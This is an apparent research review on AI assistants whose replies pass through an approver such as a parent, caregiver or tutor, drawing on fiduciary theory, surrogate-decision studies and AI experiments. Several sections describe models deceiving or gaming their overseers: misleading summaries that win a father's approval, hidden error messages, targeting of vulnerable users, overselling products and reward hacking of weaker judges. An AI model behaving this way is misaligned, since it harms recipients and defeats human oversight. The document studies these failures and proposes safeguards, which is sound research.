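This account helps families most as a check on the company. If a robot drags out a bedtime story because long sessions look good in the company's figures, the developer gains at the expense of both parent and child. The account is less useful when parent and child disagree, because it treats "the user" as one party. Suppose a mother's settings make her daughter's assistant evasive about contraception. If both are users, none of the six failures fits. If the daughter counts as part of society, the case could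 be one of favouring the user over society, which includes helping a user dominate others. But Gabriel and colleagues also think an assistant may be somewhat partial to its user, so the daughter's interests would come second to her mother's in a product she talks to every day.

They also point out that the people who rate outputs during training may shape how a model treats people quite unlike themselves. A four-year-old or someone with advanced dementia is very different from a typical rater.

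The law has long had a role for someone who holds power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's good. A *fiduciary*, such as a doctor, lawyer or trustee, owes loyalty and care to a beneficiary who is vulnerable and could never write a contract covering everything the expert might do. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, turn these duties into a six-step procedure for designers:

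1. Establish the setting in which the system will work, with its roles and rules.
2. Identify the beneficiaries.
3. Assess their interests.
4. Decide how to combine those interests if they conflict.
5. Align the system with the result, which is the duty of loyalty.
6. Take the precautions that the setting demands, which is the duty of care.

This procedure can separate the person who instructs from the person who benefits. Benthall and Shekman give the example of a medical AI that serves patients' best interests while strictly obeying its operators, who are not beneficiaries. A reading robot could treat the child as its beneficiary and the parent as its operator. The duty of impartiality would help if the company regarded both as beneficiaries. A fiduciary may give beneficiaries unequal weight, but not out of favouritism or for its own advantage. The company could therefore give a child's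 sleep more weight than a parent's quiet evening, but it could not favour the parent for paying the subscription.

Assessing the beneficiary's interests is the difficult step. Benthall and Shekman suggest using behaviour, stated preferences, measures of well-being, or a legal standard of what a reasonable person in that position would want. They concede that people may need a fiduciary because they cannot act in their own interests, which makes their behaviour a poor guide. For a woman with advanced dementia, the designer will probably have to ask her daughter. If the daughter is also the approver, the product will be checking her instructions against her own opinion of her mother's interests.

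A parent also has more authority than an operator. Parents can raise a child in their own religion, but hospital staff have no such right over a patient. The fiduciary's duty of confidentiality also doesn't settle what an assistant may tell a parent. That duty forbids fiduciaries from disclosing information about the beneficiary for their own benefit, but an assistant that tells a mother what her daughter asked may be doing so for the daughter's benefit.

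LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that nobody can say whether a system is aligned without saying for whom. Who counts as a principal depends on the context, and a system can be well aligned for one principal and badly for another. For example, the robot that quizzes the children while their father mows the lawn may suit him very well but bore them. LaCroix expects the most serious failures where the people a system affects are not the people who build, sell, regulate or use it.

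LaCroix traces misalignment to three sources: objectives that poorly represent what people want, gaps in what people know about the system, and conflicts among the people whose interests are at stake. Fixing one does not fix the others. LaCroix borrows from the economics of delegation, where two people with identical goals can still get a bad result if one knows something the other doesn't. The father mowing the lawn is in this position, no matter how much he cares about his children.

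LaCroix treats alignment as ongoing work for institutions, through audits, regulation, public consultation and ways for affected people to contest decisions, and offers no rule for whose interests should win in a particular case. LaCroix discusses a proposal by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling that people who disagree about values could still agree on a fair procedure. LaCroix thinks this would ease conflicts over authority but would not fix bad objectives or missing knowledge. Consultation is also difficult within families, where a man with advanced dementia can take part only through a proxy, who may be the approver whose decisions are in dispute.

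### Approval and benefit as two numbers

These accounts help to say whose interests matter, but a model must still choose particular outputs that have to get past an approver before they can do any good. Suppose each possible output x has a probability A(x) that the approver passes it, and a benefit B(x) to the recipient if it arrives, on a scale from 0 to 1. A blocked output gives the recipient nothing. The average benefit that a draft delivers is then

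A(x) × B(x) + (1 − A(x)) × 0 = A(x) × B(x).

In this invented example, a nine-year-old asks an assistant what is wrong with her grandfather, who has cancer. Her father approves each answer before she hears it. The first draft says that the doctors are looking after Grandpa. The second explains the illness and the treatment in words she can follow. The third adds that he may die and suggests that she visit him soon. The numbers below are also invented.

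| Draft | Approval, A | Benefit, B | Delivered benefit, A × B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The doctors are looking after him | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| 2. Explains the illness and treatment | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| 3. Adds that he may die | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

A model that maximises approval sends the first draft, which tells the girl almost nothing. A model that optimises only for her benefit sends the third, which her father blocks half the time, leaving her with no answer. A model that maximises delivered benefit sends the second. That seems the most sensible rule, because it gives no credit for a useless answer that her father would approve and accounts for the chance that he blocks a useful one.

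Unfortunately, it also rewards deceiving the father, because the score counts his approval regardless of how the model obtained it. Suppose the product shows him a one-line summary of each draft, written by the model, and he has to tap to see the full text. The model could describe the third draft as "Explains Grandpa's treatment and suggests a visit". The summary is true, but a busy father may approve the draft without learning that it mentions death. If approval rises to 0.95, the delivered benefit rises to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, well above the 0.56 of the best honest choice.

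The deception leaves the girl better off only if the model estimated B correctly. The father may have had a good reason to refuse. Perhaps her other grandfather died in the spring and she has slept badly since. If the third draft's true benefit to her is only 0.2, the disguised version gives her 0.19, about a third of what the second draft would have given her. A refusal is evidence about what is good for the recipient, and the disguise removes that evidence when the approver and the model disagree.

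A better estimate of B would not remove the incentive, since the disguised draft scores highest even if 0.9 is exactly right. A fixed penalty for misleading the father would not reliably remove it either. In this example, the disguised draft scores 0.295 more than the best honest draft, so it would still score higher under any smaller penalty, and the potential gain from disguise grows with the stakes for the recipient.

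Honesty to the approver therefore has to be a separate constraint that rules out misleading presentations before the model compares scores. Let A*(x) be the probability that the father would approve draft x if he fully understood it. A misleading summary raises A but leaves A* unchanged. If the model ranked drafts by A* × B, the third would score 0.45 however it was summarized. But the product records only whether the father pressed the button, so the company cannot determine A* from the log. It would have to enforce honesty by other means, such as having a separate system write the summaries or checking a sample of them against the full texts.

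An honest model can do better than the table suggests by offering the third draft first, then the second if the father refuses. The expected benefit is then 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.73, assuming that refusing one draft does not change his view of the other. He might also edit the third draft or tell his daughter himself, which could do her more good than any of the drafts. But reading a second draft takes more of his time, and 0.73 is less than 0.855, so the constraint is still necessary.

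A company can be honest with the approver without giving them a veto over everything. For example, it can tell parents when they sign up that no setting will stop its assistant from telling a girl where to get urgent medical help. Under Lord Fraser's conditions in the Gillick case, a doctor can bypass the parents but can't get their agreement by misdescribing the treatment.

### What models learn from partly informed approval

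The father's assistant could already write a misleading summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that training on approval can teach a model to mislead even if nobody intends it. Earlier mathematical analyses had assumed that raters see everything a model does, but this paper analyses raters who see only part of it. In its simplest example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. A rater who sees no error does not know whether the assistant left the computer alone or hid a failed installation. If she tends to assume that nothing went wrong, hiding errors earns higher ratings, and the assistant learns to hide them.

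Let G be the true value of what the assistant did, and G_obs the value the rater would infer from what she saw. Ordinary training on her ratings pushes up the average of G_obs, not of G. She overestimates the assistant by max(0, G_obs − G) and underestimates it by max(0, G − G_obs). Lang and colleagues assumed that the same events always look the same to the rater. They proved that if training produces behaviour worse than the best available, it has at least one of two faults compared with that best behaviour. In *deceptive inflation*, it increases her overestimation. In *overjustification*, it lowers the average of G to reduce her underestimation.

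Overjustification would be easy to miss in a family product. Suppose a tutoring app sends parents a weekly list of completed exercises. Training the app on the parents' ratings could lead it to explain less, because explanations don't appear on the list, and to take up the child's time with exercises she doesn't need in order to reassure her parents.

Developers who know what raters see and what raters conclude from it can sometimes correct for the missing information, but in other cases the ratings remain ambiguous. A company knows exactly what its screen shows a parent but knows much less about how the parent interprets it.

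Some approvers will also be easier to mislead than others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A company that tested its product on typical parents could miss this behavior.

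### Ratings given after the outcome

If raters judge too early, one remedy is to let them see what happened first. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a shopping chatbot that knew each product's features and price, which customers had to ask about. They trained one version on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the rater had also seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought really had 8K resolution. A larger language model played the customers and raters during training. The version trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that products met the customer's requirements when they did not.

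The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one version or the other. Right after the conversation, buyers gave the version trained on immediate ratings an average of 3.74 out of 5 and the version trained with hindsight 3.69. When they learned whether their purchase met the requirements, the first score fell to 2.65 while the second barely changed, at 3.71. Liang and colleagues also scored the buyers' choices, giving −1 for a purchase that missed the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. The averages were −0.16 with immediate ratings and 0.43 with hindsight. The rates of regret, based on whether buyers wanted to return the item, were 64% and 23%. The chatbots were small, older models, but the incentive to oversell comes from the timing of the ratings, and a more capable model could probably oversell more effectively.

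Hindsight helps because the simulated outcome does not depend on how the chatbot described the product. But the shopper in this experiment both gives the rating and receives the television. A father can rate an answer to his daughter in hindsight only if he learns how she took it, perhaps by listening with her or asking her at bedtime. Simulating the outcome would also be much harder, because there is no specification to check for whether a child has understood that her grandfather may die, as there is for whether a television has 8K resolution.

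### When the judge is weaker than the model

An approver who reads every word of an output can still be fooled into approving a wrong answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind that trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style maths problems. The reward was approval from a smaller Gemini model, which read each solution but did not have the correct answer. As training continued, approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, and the smaller model became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. This happened sooner when an even weaker model did the judging.

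The researchers then added a critic, which argued to the judge that the solution was wrong. The same model played both solver and critic. The two split a fixed reward according to the judge's votes, so if six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge stayed reliable for much longer with the critic. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and largely held up as training continued. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

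A product could also give approvers a critic. Beside the cheerful summary of the third draft, a second model might write, "This answer tells her that Grandpa may die," which would directly counter the disguise. But the critic is also rewarded for winning. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to impose limits of up to 150 words, which sometimes kept the critic from explaining its objection properly. A parent who met a long objection to every answer might block everything or stop reading the objections.

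It may also help to check a few outputs against known correct answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward depended on an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions. Late in training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to get a "Yes" from the evaluator for wrong solutions, and its written reasoning had become formulaic and detached from the task. Including known answers for 10% of the problems, or even 1%, prevented the collapse.

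If something similar holds for families, a company could closely study a small sample of sessions, by watching them or asking the recipients, and use the results to correct the approvers' ratings. It would not need to know how every story affected every child. The sample would probably have to be larger than 1%, because maths problems have answer keys, while two people watching the same child may disagree about what she got out of a story.

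None of these experiments had a recipient separate from the rater, so they cannot show how large the problem would be in a family product. It could well be worse there, because a parent may never discover that a story was wrong, as a shopper eventually does with a television. Much depends on how the company uses approvals. If the father's decision only determines whether one draft goes out and is never used in training, the model cannot learn his blind spots. But the company might still compare two versions of the model's instructions and keep the one whose drafts parents block less often. The approval rate would not show whether that version was writing better answers, blander answers or vaguer summaries.

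## How well approvers know what recipients want

A father who checks what an assistant tells his daughter about her grandfather's cancer has to judge what she wants to know and what would help her. Hardly anyone has measured how good these judgements are in families that use AI, but medical researchers have spent decades comparing what patients want with what their relatives think they want.

### Relatives' predictions about treatment

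Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 similarly designed studies and found that relatives correctly predicted patients' treatment choices about 68% of the time. Researchers described an illness to a patient and asked whether he would want a particular treatment. They then asked his *surrogate*, the relative or friend who would decide for him, to predict his answer. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a ventilator for months, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive him if his heart stops. The studies covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so 68% is a modest result for close relatives. In several studies, doctors' predictions were even less accurate.

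In the review, predictions were no more accurate when patients chose their surrogates or when the two talked beforehand. Research on dementia is a little more encouraging. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) found a median accuracy of 71%, and five of the articles it reviewed found that planning or discussion helped. In a 1998 study led by Sulmasy, for example, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high if the patient had talked to the surrogate about end-of-life care in detail. But pairs who talk in that much detail may understand each other better anyway, and two analyses by Moorman, each covering 2,750 pairs, found that planning did not reduce errors.

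Seeing a concrete example may help approvers more than a general discussion. In an experiment that Clayton and colleagues describe, all the surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with only a third of those who heard a verbal description. With 14 pairs, the result is only suggestive, but it favours showing approvers the actual story or reply instead of a label such as "mild peril".

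In hypothetical scenarios, the patient has to guess his own future wishes, and nobody can check the guess once he is too ill to answer. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that relatives do worse in real emergencies, when they are grieving and struggling to follow the medical facts. More than 90% of the scenarios concerned treatment to save or prolong life, a choice that few relatives have watched the patient make. A mother who reads to her son most nights has seen him react to hundreds of stories, so she may be much better at predicting which ones he will like than relatives are at predicting treatment choices.

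### Why high agreement can mean little

Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, interviewed 200 patients in a Michigan emergency department, none of whom had come in with a stroke, and the person each would want as a surrogate. Both had to choose a treatment for an imagined stroke. In the first scenario, they could choose a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment:

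| | Patient chose the drug | Patient chose no treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate chose the drug | 95.5% | 2% |
| Surrogate chose no treatment | 2% | 0.5% |

The pairs agreed 96% of the time, which sounds excellent. But almost everyone chose the drug, so most pairs would have agreed even if the surrogates had known nothing about the patients. *Cohen's kappa* is a statistic that corrects for this:

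κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pairs that agreed, and p_e is the share that would agree by chance if patients and surrogates each kept their overall rate of choosing the drug but their answers were unrelated. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals chance, and negative when it is worse than chance.

In this scenario, 97.5% of patients chose the drug (95.5% + 2%), and so did 97.5% of surrogates. By chance, both would choose it in 0.975 × 0.975 = 95.06% of pairs, and both would refuse it in 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.06%. That makes p_e about 0.951, and

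κ = (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18.

The surrogates therefore achieved only about 18% of the possible improvement over chance.

Bryant and colleagues warn against reading too much into this figure. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, a few pairs determine kappa, a problem statisticians call the kappa paradox. They also report a Gwet's AC1 of 0.96, a measure that assumes much less agreement by chance when answers are this lopsided.

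Which measure to use depends on the question. Patients would get the treatment they chose 96% of the time. To find out whether surrogates can recognise a patient who wants something unusual, we should look at the five patients who refused the drug. Only one of their surrogates refused it too. The next two scenarios show the same pattern. Nineteen patients preferred a procedure to remove the clot, and two of their surrogates chose it. Forty-three wanted to join a conventional drug trial, and nine of their surrogates agreed.

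The fourth scenario offered a trial that would assign more patients to whichever treatment was doing better. Patients were fairly evenly divided over it, so surrogates could not do well by choosing the popular option. Agreement fell to 49%, and kappa was −0.02. Yet surrogates rated their certainty that the patient had made the same choice at 7.5 out of 10 on average, not far below the 8.4 for the first scenario.

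A company could easily make the same mistake when testing a product. Suppose a therapist picks 100 phrases for a young man's speech device, and he agrees with 96 of them. If those 96 are phrases almost anyone would want, such as "I'm thirsty" and "Where's the toilet?", the score is weak evidence that she knows him well. The company would learn more by asking him which phrases are missing.

### How sure people are

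Confidence is a poor guide to how well someone knows a partner. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of 667 people aged 50 and over in Switzerland to compare what people thought their partners wanted at the end of life with what the partners said they wanted. More than 80% of people thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well.

People predicted how much eleven things, such as living without pain or receiving spiritual support, mattered to their partner. On average, they chose their partner's exact answer on a four-point scale for 5.1 of the eleven, and correctly judged whether the thing was important at all for 8.6. They did best on pain, where only 7.5% were wrong about its importance, but almost everyone wants to avoid pain. They did worst on whether their partner cared about choosing where to die, which 42% got wrong. People who said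 they knew their partner's wishes very well averaged only about two-thirds of a correct answer more, out of eleven, than people who said they did not.

On some questions, people would have predicted their partner's wishes more accurately by giving the most common answer. For example, about 95% of respondents wanted to forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were unlikely to regain the capacity to decide, so that guess would have been right about 95% of the time. Only 81% predicted their partner's answer correctly, while 8% were wrong and the rest didn't know.

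### Quality of life and what people value

An approver who decides based on the recipient's best interests needs to know how the recipient's life is going. Family caregivers usually rate the quality of life of someone with dementia lower than that person does. Parents of children with chronic illnesses also tend to rate their children's quality of life lower than the children do, while parents of healthy children tend to rate it somewhat higher.

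In a 2017 study of 235 patient-surrogate pairs, led by Bravo and included in Clayton and colleagues' review, differences between the two people's ratings of the patient's quality of life predicted the surrogate's mistakes about which treatments the patient would want. This was true for all three illnesses described. A daughter who thinks her mother's life is bleak may well expect her mother to refuse treatments she would in fact accept.

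Caregivers also tend to underestimate how much people with dementia care about things. In a 2009 study led by Whitlatch, caregivers generally knew which values were important to the person, but they underrated the importance of 16 of the 24 values. A 2019 study led by Miller found that three-quarters of caregivers shared the person's understanding of what mattered in their care. The rest underestimated how much things mattered to the person, most clearly who provides the care, not being a burden, and social activities. Another study found that caregivers' and patients' views differed slightly more each year as the disease progressed. Parents in the reading-robot study also sometimes underestimated their children.

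Because these errors mostly go in one direction, a company can partly correct for them. A son who underrates how much his mother values company may set her assistant to give medication reminders and little else. The assistant could start with some conversation switched on and let him reduce it if she seems not to want it. His underestimate would then do less harm, because he would have to see her reaction before removing something she might enjoy.

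### What parents do not know about their children's use of AI

Parents can't judge what a chatbot should say to a teenager if they don't know what the teenager uses it for. *Exploring Parent-Child Perceptions on Safety in Generative AI* (Yu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 13 parents and seven teenagers in the United States and an analysis of teenagers' Reddit posts. The parents mostly assumed teenagers used AI for schoolwork or out of curiosity, but teenagers described using chatbots as friends and confidants, for virtual relationships, and as extra participants in group chats.

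The two groups therefore worried about different things. Parents worried about data collection, misinformation and inappropriate content. They knew that chatbots might collect names and locations, but did not fully realize that a teenager might tell a chatbot about a trauma, a medical problem or their sex life. Teenagers were more worried about becoming addicted to a virtual relationship, about classmates using AI to harass people, and about others using their personal data to make chatbots or memes.

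The sample is too small to show how common these gaps are, and the interviews took place in early 2024, before ChatGPT and Meta AI had their current parental controls. Meta's topic list could now correct some parents' assumptions, but parents would not learn from its broad labels that their daughter regards the chatbot as her boyfriend. A parent who worries mainly about explicit content might see that the filter is on and conclude that nothing else needs attention.

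### When clinicians and patients judge the same replies

Professional approvers can also misjudge what recipients will find helpful. Some US health systems use software that drafts replies to patients' online messages, which a doctor or nurse can send, edit or discard. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of such drafts. Most relied on clinicians' ratings, and only five included patients or other lay people.

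In a 2024 study led by Kim, six clinicians rated the information and empathy in AI and clinician replies to 59 messages, and 30 lay people rated their satisfaction with the replies. The lay people were more satisfied with the AI's replies than with the clinicians' in every medical specialty, but their satisfaction did not consistently match the six clinicians' ratings. They were more satisfied with clinicians' replies when these were longer, while the length of the AI's replies made no difference. Some of the mismatch is unsurprising because a reply can be accurate without being satisfying, and a doctor who approves a short, correct answer may not realise that the patient finds it curt.

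Not every comparison favours the AI. In a dermatology study led by Reynolds, seven physicians and three other raters mostly preferred the physicians' replies to those of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Patients' satisfaction can't replace a clinician's check, because a patient could be satisfied with a dangerous reply. A cancer study led by Chen found that about 7% of GPT-4's drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. It would make sense to use clinicians' ratings to judge whether a reply is safe and patients' ratings to judge whether it is clear and kind.

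Patients' opinions of a reply also depend on who they think wrote it. In a 2024 urology study led by Robinson, five volunteers preferred the chatbots' replies to the urologists' but identified the author correctly only 59% of the time. They gave higher empathy ratings to replies they thought a human had written, including some written by a chatbot.

The largest study, led by Cavalier in 2025, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee. They read replies to three invented messages of varying seriousness. Physicians wrote some replies and lightly edited GPT-3.5 drafts for the others. Respondents preferred the AI drafts, however serious the message and whether or not they knew about the AI. Telling them about it reduced their satisfaction slightly, but they still wanted to know, and they liked the shortest disclosure best. Disclosure therefore seems to carry little risk for companies,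 at least when a doctor has reviewed the reply. It is much less clear whether a child or someone with dementia would react the same way.

### Predicting a person's wishes from data

If relatives often guess wrong about what a patient would want, software might guess better. A *patient preference predictor* estimates from data what a patient who can no longer decide would have chosen. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, the idea dates to 2007, and Annette Rid and David Wendler set it out formally in 2014. They suggested surveying many people about their characteristics, values and treatment preferences, then using the answers to estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would want.

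The first attempt, by Shalowitz and colleagues, used a very simple rule from opinion research. They predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would not want it otherwise. They tested the rule on the scenarios from the earlier studies that gave enough detail, which were probably easier than the rest. The rule was right 78.5% of the time without using any information about the individual patient, while surrogates, who knew the patient personally, were right 78.4% of the time.

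*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes a more sophisticated predictor of whether people would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. It was built with data on 1,811 participants in the Swiss part of the survey that Meier and colleagues used. One version used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time. That figure is less impressive given that always predicting "yes" would have been right for 63% of people in Meier and colleagues' smaller sample.

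Language models could in principle use much richer information, such as a person's letters or past choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4, now an old model, sample answers from 50 synthetic cancer patients generated from real patients' answers. Each question offered two treatments that differed in cost, expected survival and side effects. With 28 sample answers, GPT-4 correctly predicted about 70% of a patient's other choices. When the researchers varied the number of samples, accuracy rose from 53% with five to 64% with ten and then levelled off.

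The same team then tested GPT-4 on 605 synthetic kidney patients with more varied preferences. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026) reports that GPT-4 was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one previous choice and 80% after seeing five. The four further choices added less than five percentage points, so most of this accuracy may come from what patients have in common. Synthetic patients may be easier to predict than real ones, because a statistical model generated their choices.

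*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could predict individual people's views on who should receive a donor kidney. Giving the models 20 of a person's previous decisions produced little or no consistent improvement. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions predicted 82% of the person's other choices between two patients, so the examples contained enough information, but the language models did not use it well. A family product that puts a few of a grandmother's past choices into a prompt may adapt to her much less than the family assumes.

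### Objections to preference predictors

The simplest objection to predicting what a patient wants is that the prediction often can't be checked. Ahmad, a researcher at the University of Washington, is preparing to test models on hospital data, but Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* explains that he can check a prediction only if the patient survives and can later confirm it. Another team, writing for BMJ, could not settle what a resuscitation predictor should predict: the instruction in the patient's file, the one the patient would have wanted, or the one that patient and doctor would have agreed on after discussion. A model trained on the files could simply learn what doctors tend to record.

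In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend predicting a patient's preferences with a language model adapted to that person's data. They argue that human surrogates' predictions are also hard to check, and that researchers could compare both with what people said shortly before losing capacity. This is a good reply to anyone who trusts relatives but not software, but it does not address preferences that change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review that found about 30% of patients change their treatment preferences unpredictably, which limits the accuracy of any prediction.

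Georg Starke and Ralf Jox object that respecting patients means understanding their reasons as well as predicting their choices, and that a model cannot understand reasons. They later helped to build the Swiss predictor. Earp and colleagues answer that whether a model can understand depends on what we mean by understanding, and that people don't always reason their way to a preference. Perhaps the stronger argument for relatives is that we can question them about their reasons, while a prediction of 71% gives us no reasons to discuss. For example, if a daughter says that her father would refuse the operation because he hated being helpless after his last one, his doctor can point out that this recovery would take only two days.

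Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if someone's messages contain evidence of what she wanted, her family can read them and doesn't need a personalised predictor. If they don't, the model falls back on what similar people want and presents that as her view. This second point is convincing, but Marchegiani underestimates how hard it would be to find four relevant remarks in twenty years of email. A search tool that shows the family those remarks would solve that problem without predicting anything. It would also help with everyday decisions. A son deciding whether his mother's assistant should read her the news would probably learn more from her old complaints about the radio than from a percentage estimating how likely she is to want it.

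Predictors may also serve some groups worse than others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that medical records often omit the preferences of marginalised patients. Even accurate predictions may be troubling, since Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have orders against resuscitation, partly because of historical mistrust. A model could correctly predict that a man would want every possible treatment when he really wants a hospital he can trust to treat him properly.

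For children, a further question is which preferences to predict. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, discuss Hannah Jones, a British girl whose refusal of a heart transplant made the news in 2008. She later accepted one, and at 18 she said she was glad she had changed her mind. Wilkinson and colleagues think that a reliable prediction of this change would have been a reason to oppose her refusal. It would bear on her best interests but would not amount to substituted judgment. They also warn that predictions about children can be self-reinforcing. If an assistant predicts that a girl will love science and fills her evenings with it, she may come to love science because of the prediction.

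Surrogates mostly like the idea of a predictor, provided they remain in charge. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Twenty-one would support using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. Some thought it would give them a starting point or make them feel less alone with the decision. But 24 thought the surrogate should decide whether to use it. Five felt no need for it because they believed they already knew what the patient wanted, though Meier and colleagues found this kind of confidence unreliable. Six decided by what they thought was best for the patient, so a prediction of the patient's choice would not have answered their question. Five feared that hospitals might use predictions to deny people expensive care.

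In earlier research that Howard and colleagues cite, however, most patients cared more about getting the treatment they would have chosen than about sparing their relatives stress. They would presumably want an accurate predictor used even if their relatives preferred not to use it. Howard and colleagues suggest that patients and surrogates discuss this in advance, and that patients who cannot reach agreement consider naming a different surrogate. Someone who appoints an approver for her assistant could also record whether the approver may overrule a prediction based on her past choices.

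## What approvers catch and what they miss

A son may know exactly how his mother likes people to speak to her and still approve a medication reminder with the wrong dose. Knowing her well helps protect her only if he also notices what is wrong with the draft.

### Review as a filter

An approver's review works like a filter. Three quantities determine what gets through:

- the error rate, e, which is the share of drafts that are faulty;
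- the detection rate, d, which is the share of faulty drafts that the approver stops or corrects;
- the rate of needless edits, f, which is the share of sound drafts that the approver changes or blocks.

A fault reaches the recipient if the draft contains one and the approver misses it, which happens in a share e × (1 − d) of all drafts. If we assume that approvers who miss a fault send the draft as it is, the share of drafts they send unchanged is

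(1 − e) × (1 − f) + e × (1 − d).

The left-hand term counts sound drafts that the approver leaves alone, and the right-hand term counts faulty drafts that slip through. A company's log shows only the total. In this invented example, two parents each review 100 bedtime stories:

| | Good drafts, careful parent | Poor drafts, hurried parent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty stories | 2 | 20 |
| Faulty stories caught | 2 | 4 |
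| Sound stories changed needlessly | 4 | 2 |
| Stories sent unchanged | 94 | 94 |
| Faulty stories the child hears | 0 | 16 |

Both parents approve 94% of stories, but one child hears no faulty stories and the other hears 16. To tell the two cases apart, the company would need to test parents on drafts with known faults or have someone else check a sample of the approved stories.

Whether an edit is needless depends on whose preferences count. When a therapist deletes a swear word from a young man's speech device, she is correcting a fault by her standard but spoiling a good phrase by his.

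### Tutors supervising an AI in school

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial in maths lessons where each AI output needed a person's approval. Eedi runs an online maths platform, and LearnLM is a Google model adapted for teaching. The trial used a version based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since surpassed. It ran in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools.

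When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered help and then repeated the question. For 91 pupils, the help was a prewritten hint that matched their mistake. The other 74 got an online chat with a tutor. For each chat, the platform randomly assigned the tutor to work alone or supervise LearnLM. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, did both. When supervising, they read every draft and revised or replaced it until they were happy to send it as their own. Pupils had been told that tutors might use AI, but the screen didn't show which chats involved it.

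The results, adjusted for how well each pupil had done before the trial, were:

| Help | Corrected the mistake on the next try | Got any later question in the unit right | Got the first question on the next topic right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Tutor alone | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of chat were clearly better than the hints at helping pupils correct mistakes. On the next topic, pupils did 5.5 percentage points better after a supervised chat than after a chat with a tutor alone, but the 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true difference, runs from −1.4 to 12.4. The LearnLM Team and Eedi estimated a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better, which is promising, but the data are also compatible with no difference. The trial may have understated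 the benefit, because some tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning from the drafts and could have used them when working alone.

None of this shows what the tutors' approval added, because no pupils used LearnLM unsupervised. The tutors changed about a quarter of the drafts. Pupils using LearnLM alone would have scored below 66.2% on the next topic if those changes helped, but they might have scored higher if the tutors cut short some questions that would have made pupils think.

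### What the tutors changed

LearnLM wrote 3,617 drafts, and the tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4%) unedited. Many of the other 926 needed very little work. Some tutors only deleted an emoji, and the median edit changed 59 characters.

Pacing was the most common reason for an edit, at 44.3%. LearnLM tended to keep asking pupils to explain an answer they had already got right, and tutors stepped in before the pupils lost patience. Another 33.6% of edits made a message clearer or more accurate. In one, LearnLM had asked a pupil reading a graph what subtracting 0 from 20 meant "in this context", and the tutor asked instead how many students were in the class. Tone or persona accounted for 19.5%. One tutor liked to greet pupils she had already helped, which LearnLM could not do because it had no record of earlier chats.

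Pacing edits are hard to classify as necessary or not. Letting a pupil move on when he wants to satisfies him now, but he may learn less. The tutors had to weigh frustration against the value of a harder question, and the trial did not test whether they judged this correctly.

The reported error rate is almost no help in estimating what share of errors tutors catch. The LearnLM Team and Eedi found five factual errors and no harmful content, and they give the errors as 0.1% of all 3,617 drafts. But the tutors who later looked for errors examined only the 926 drafts that a tutor had changed. Nobody did the same check on the 2,691 drafts sent unchanged, where most of any missed errors would be.

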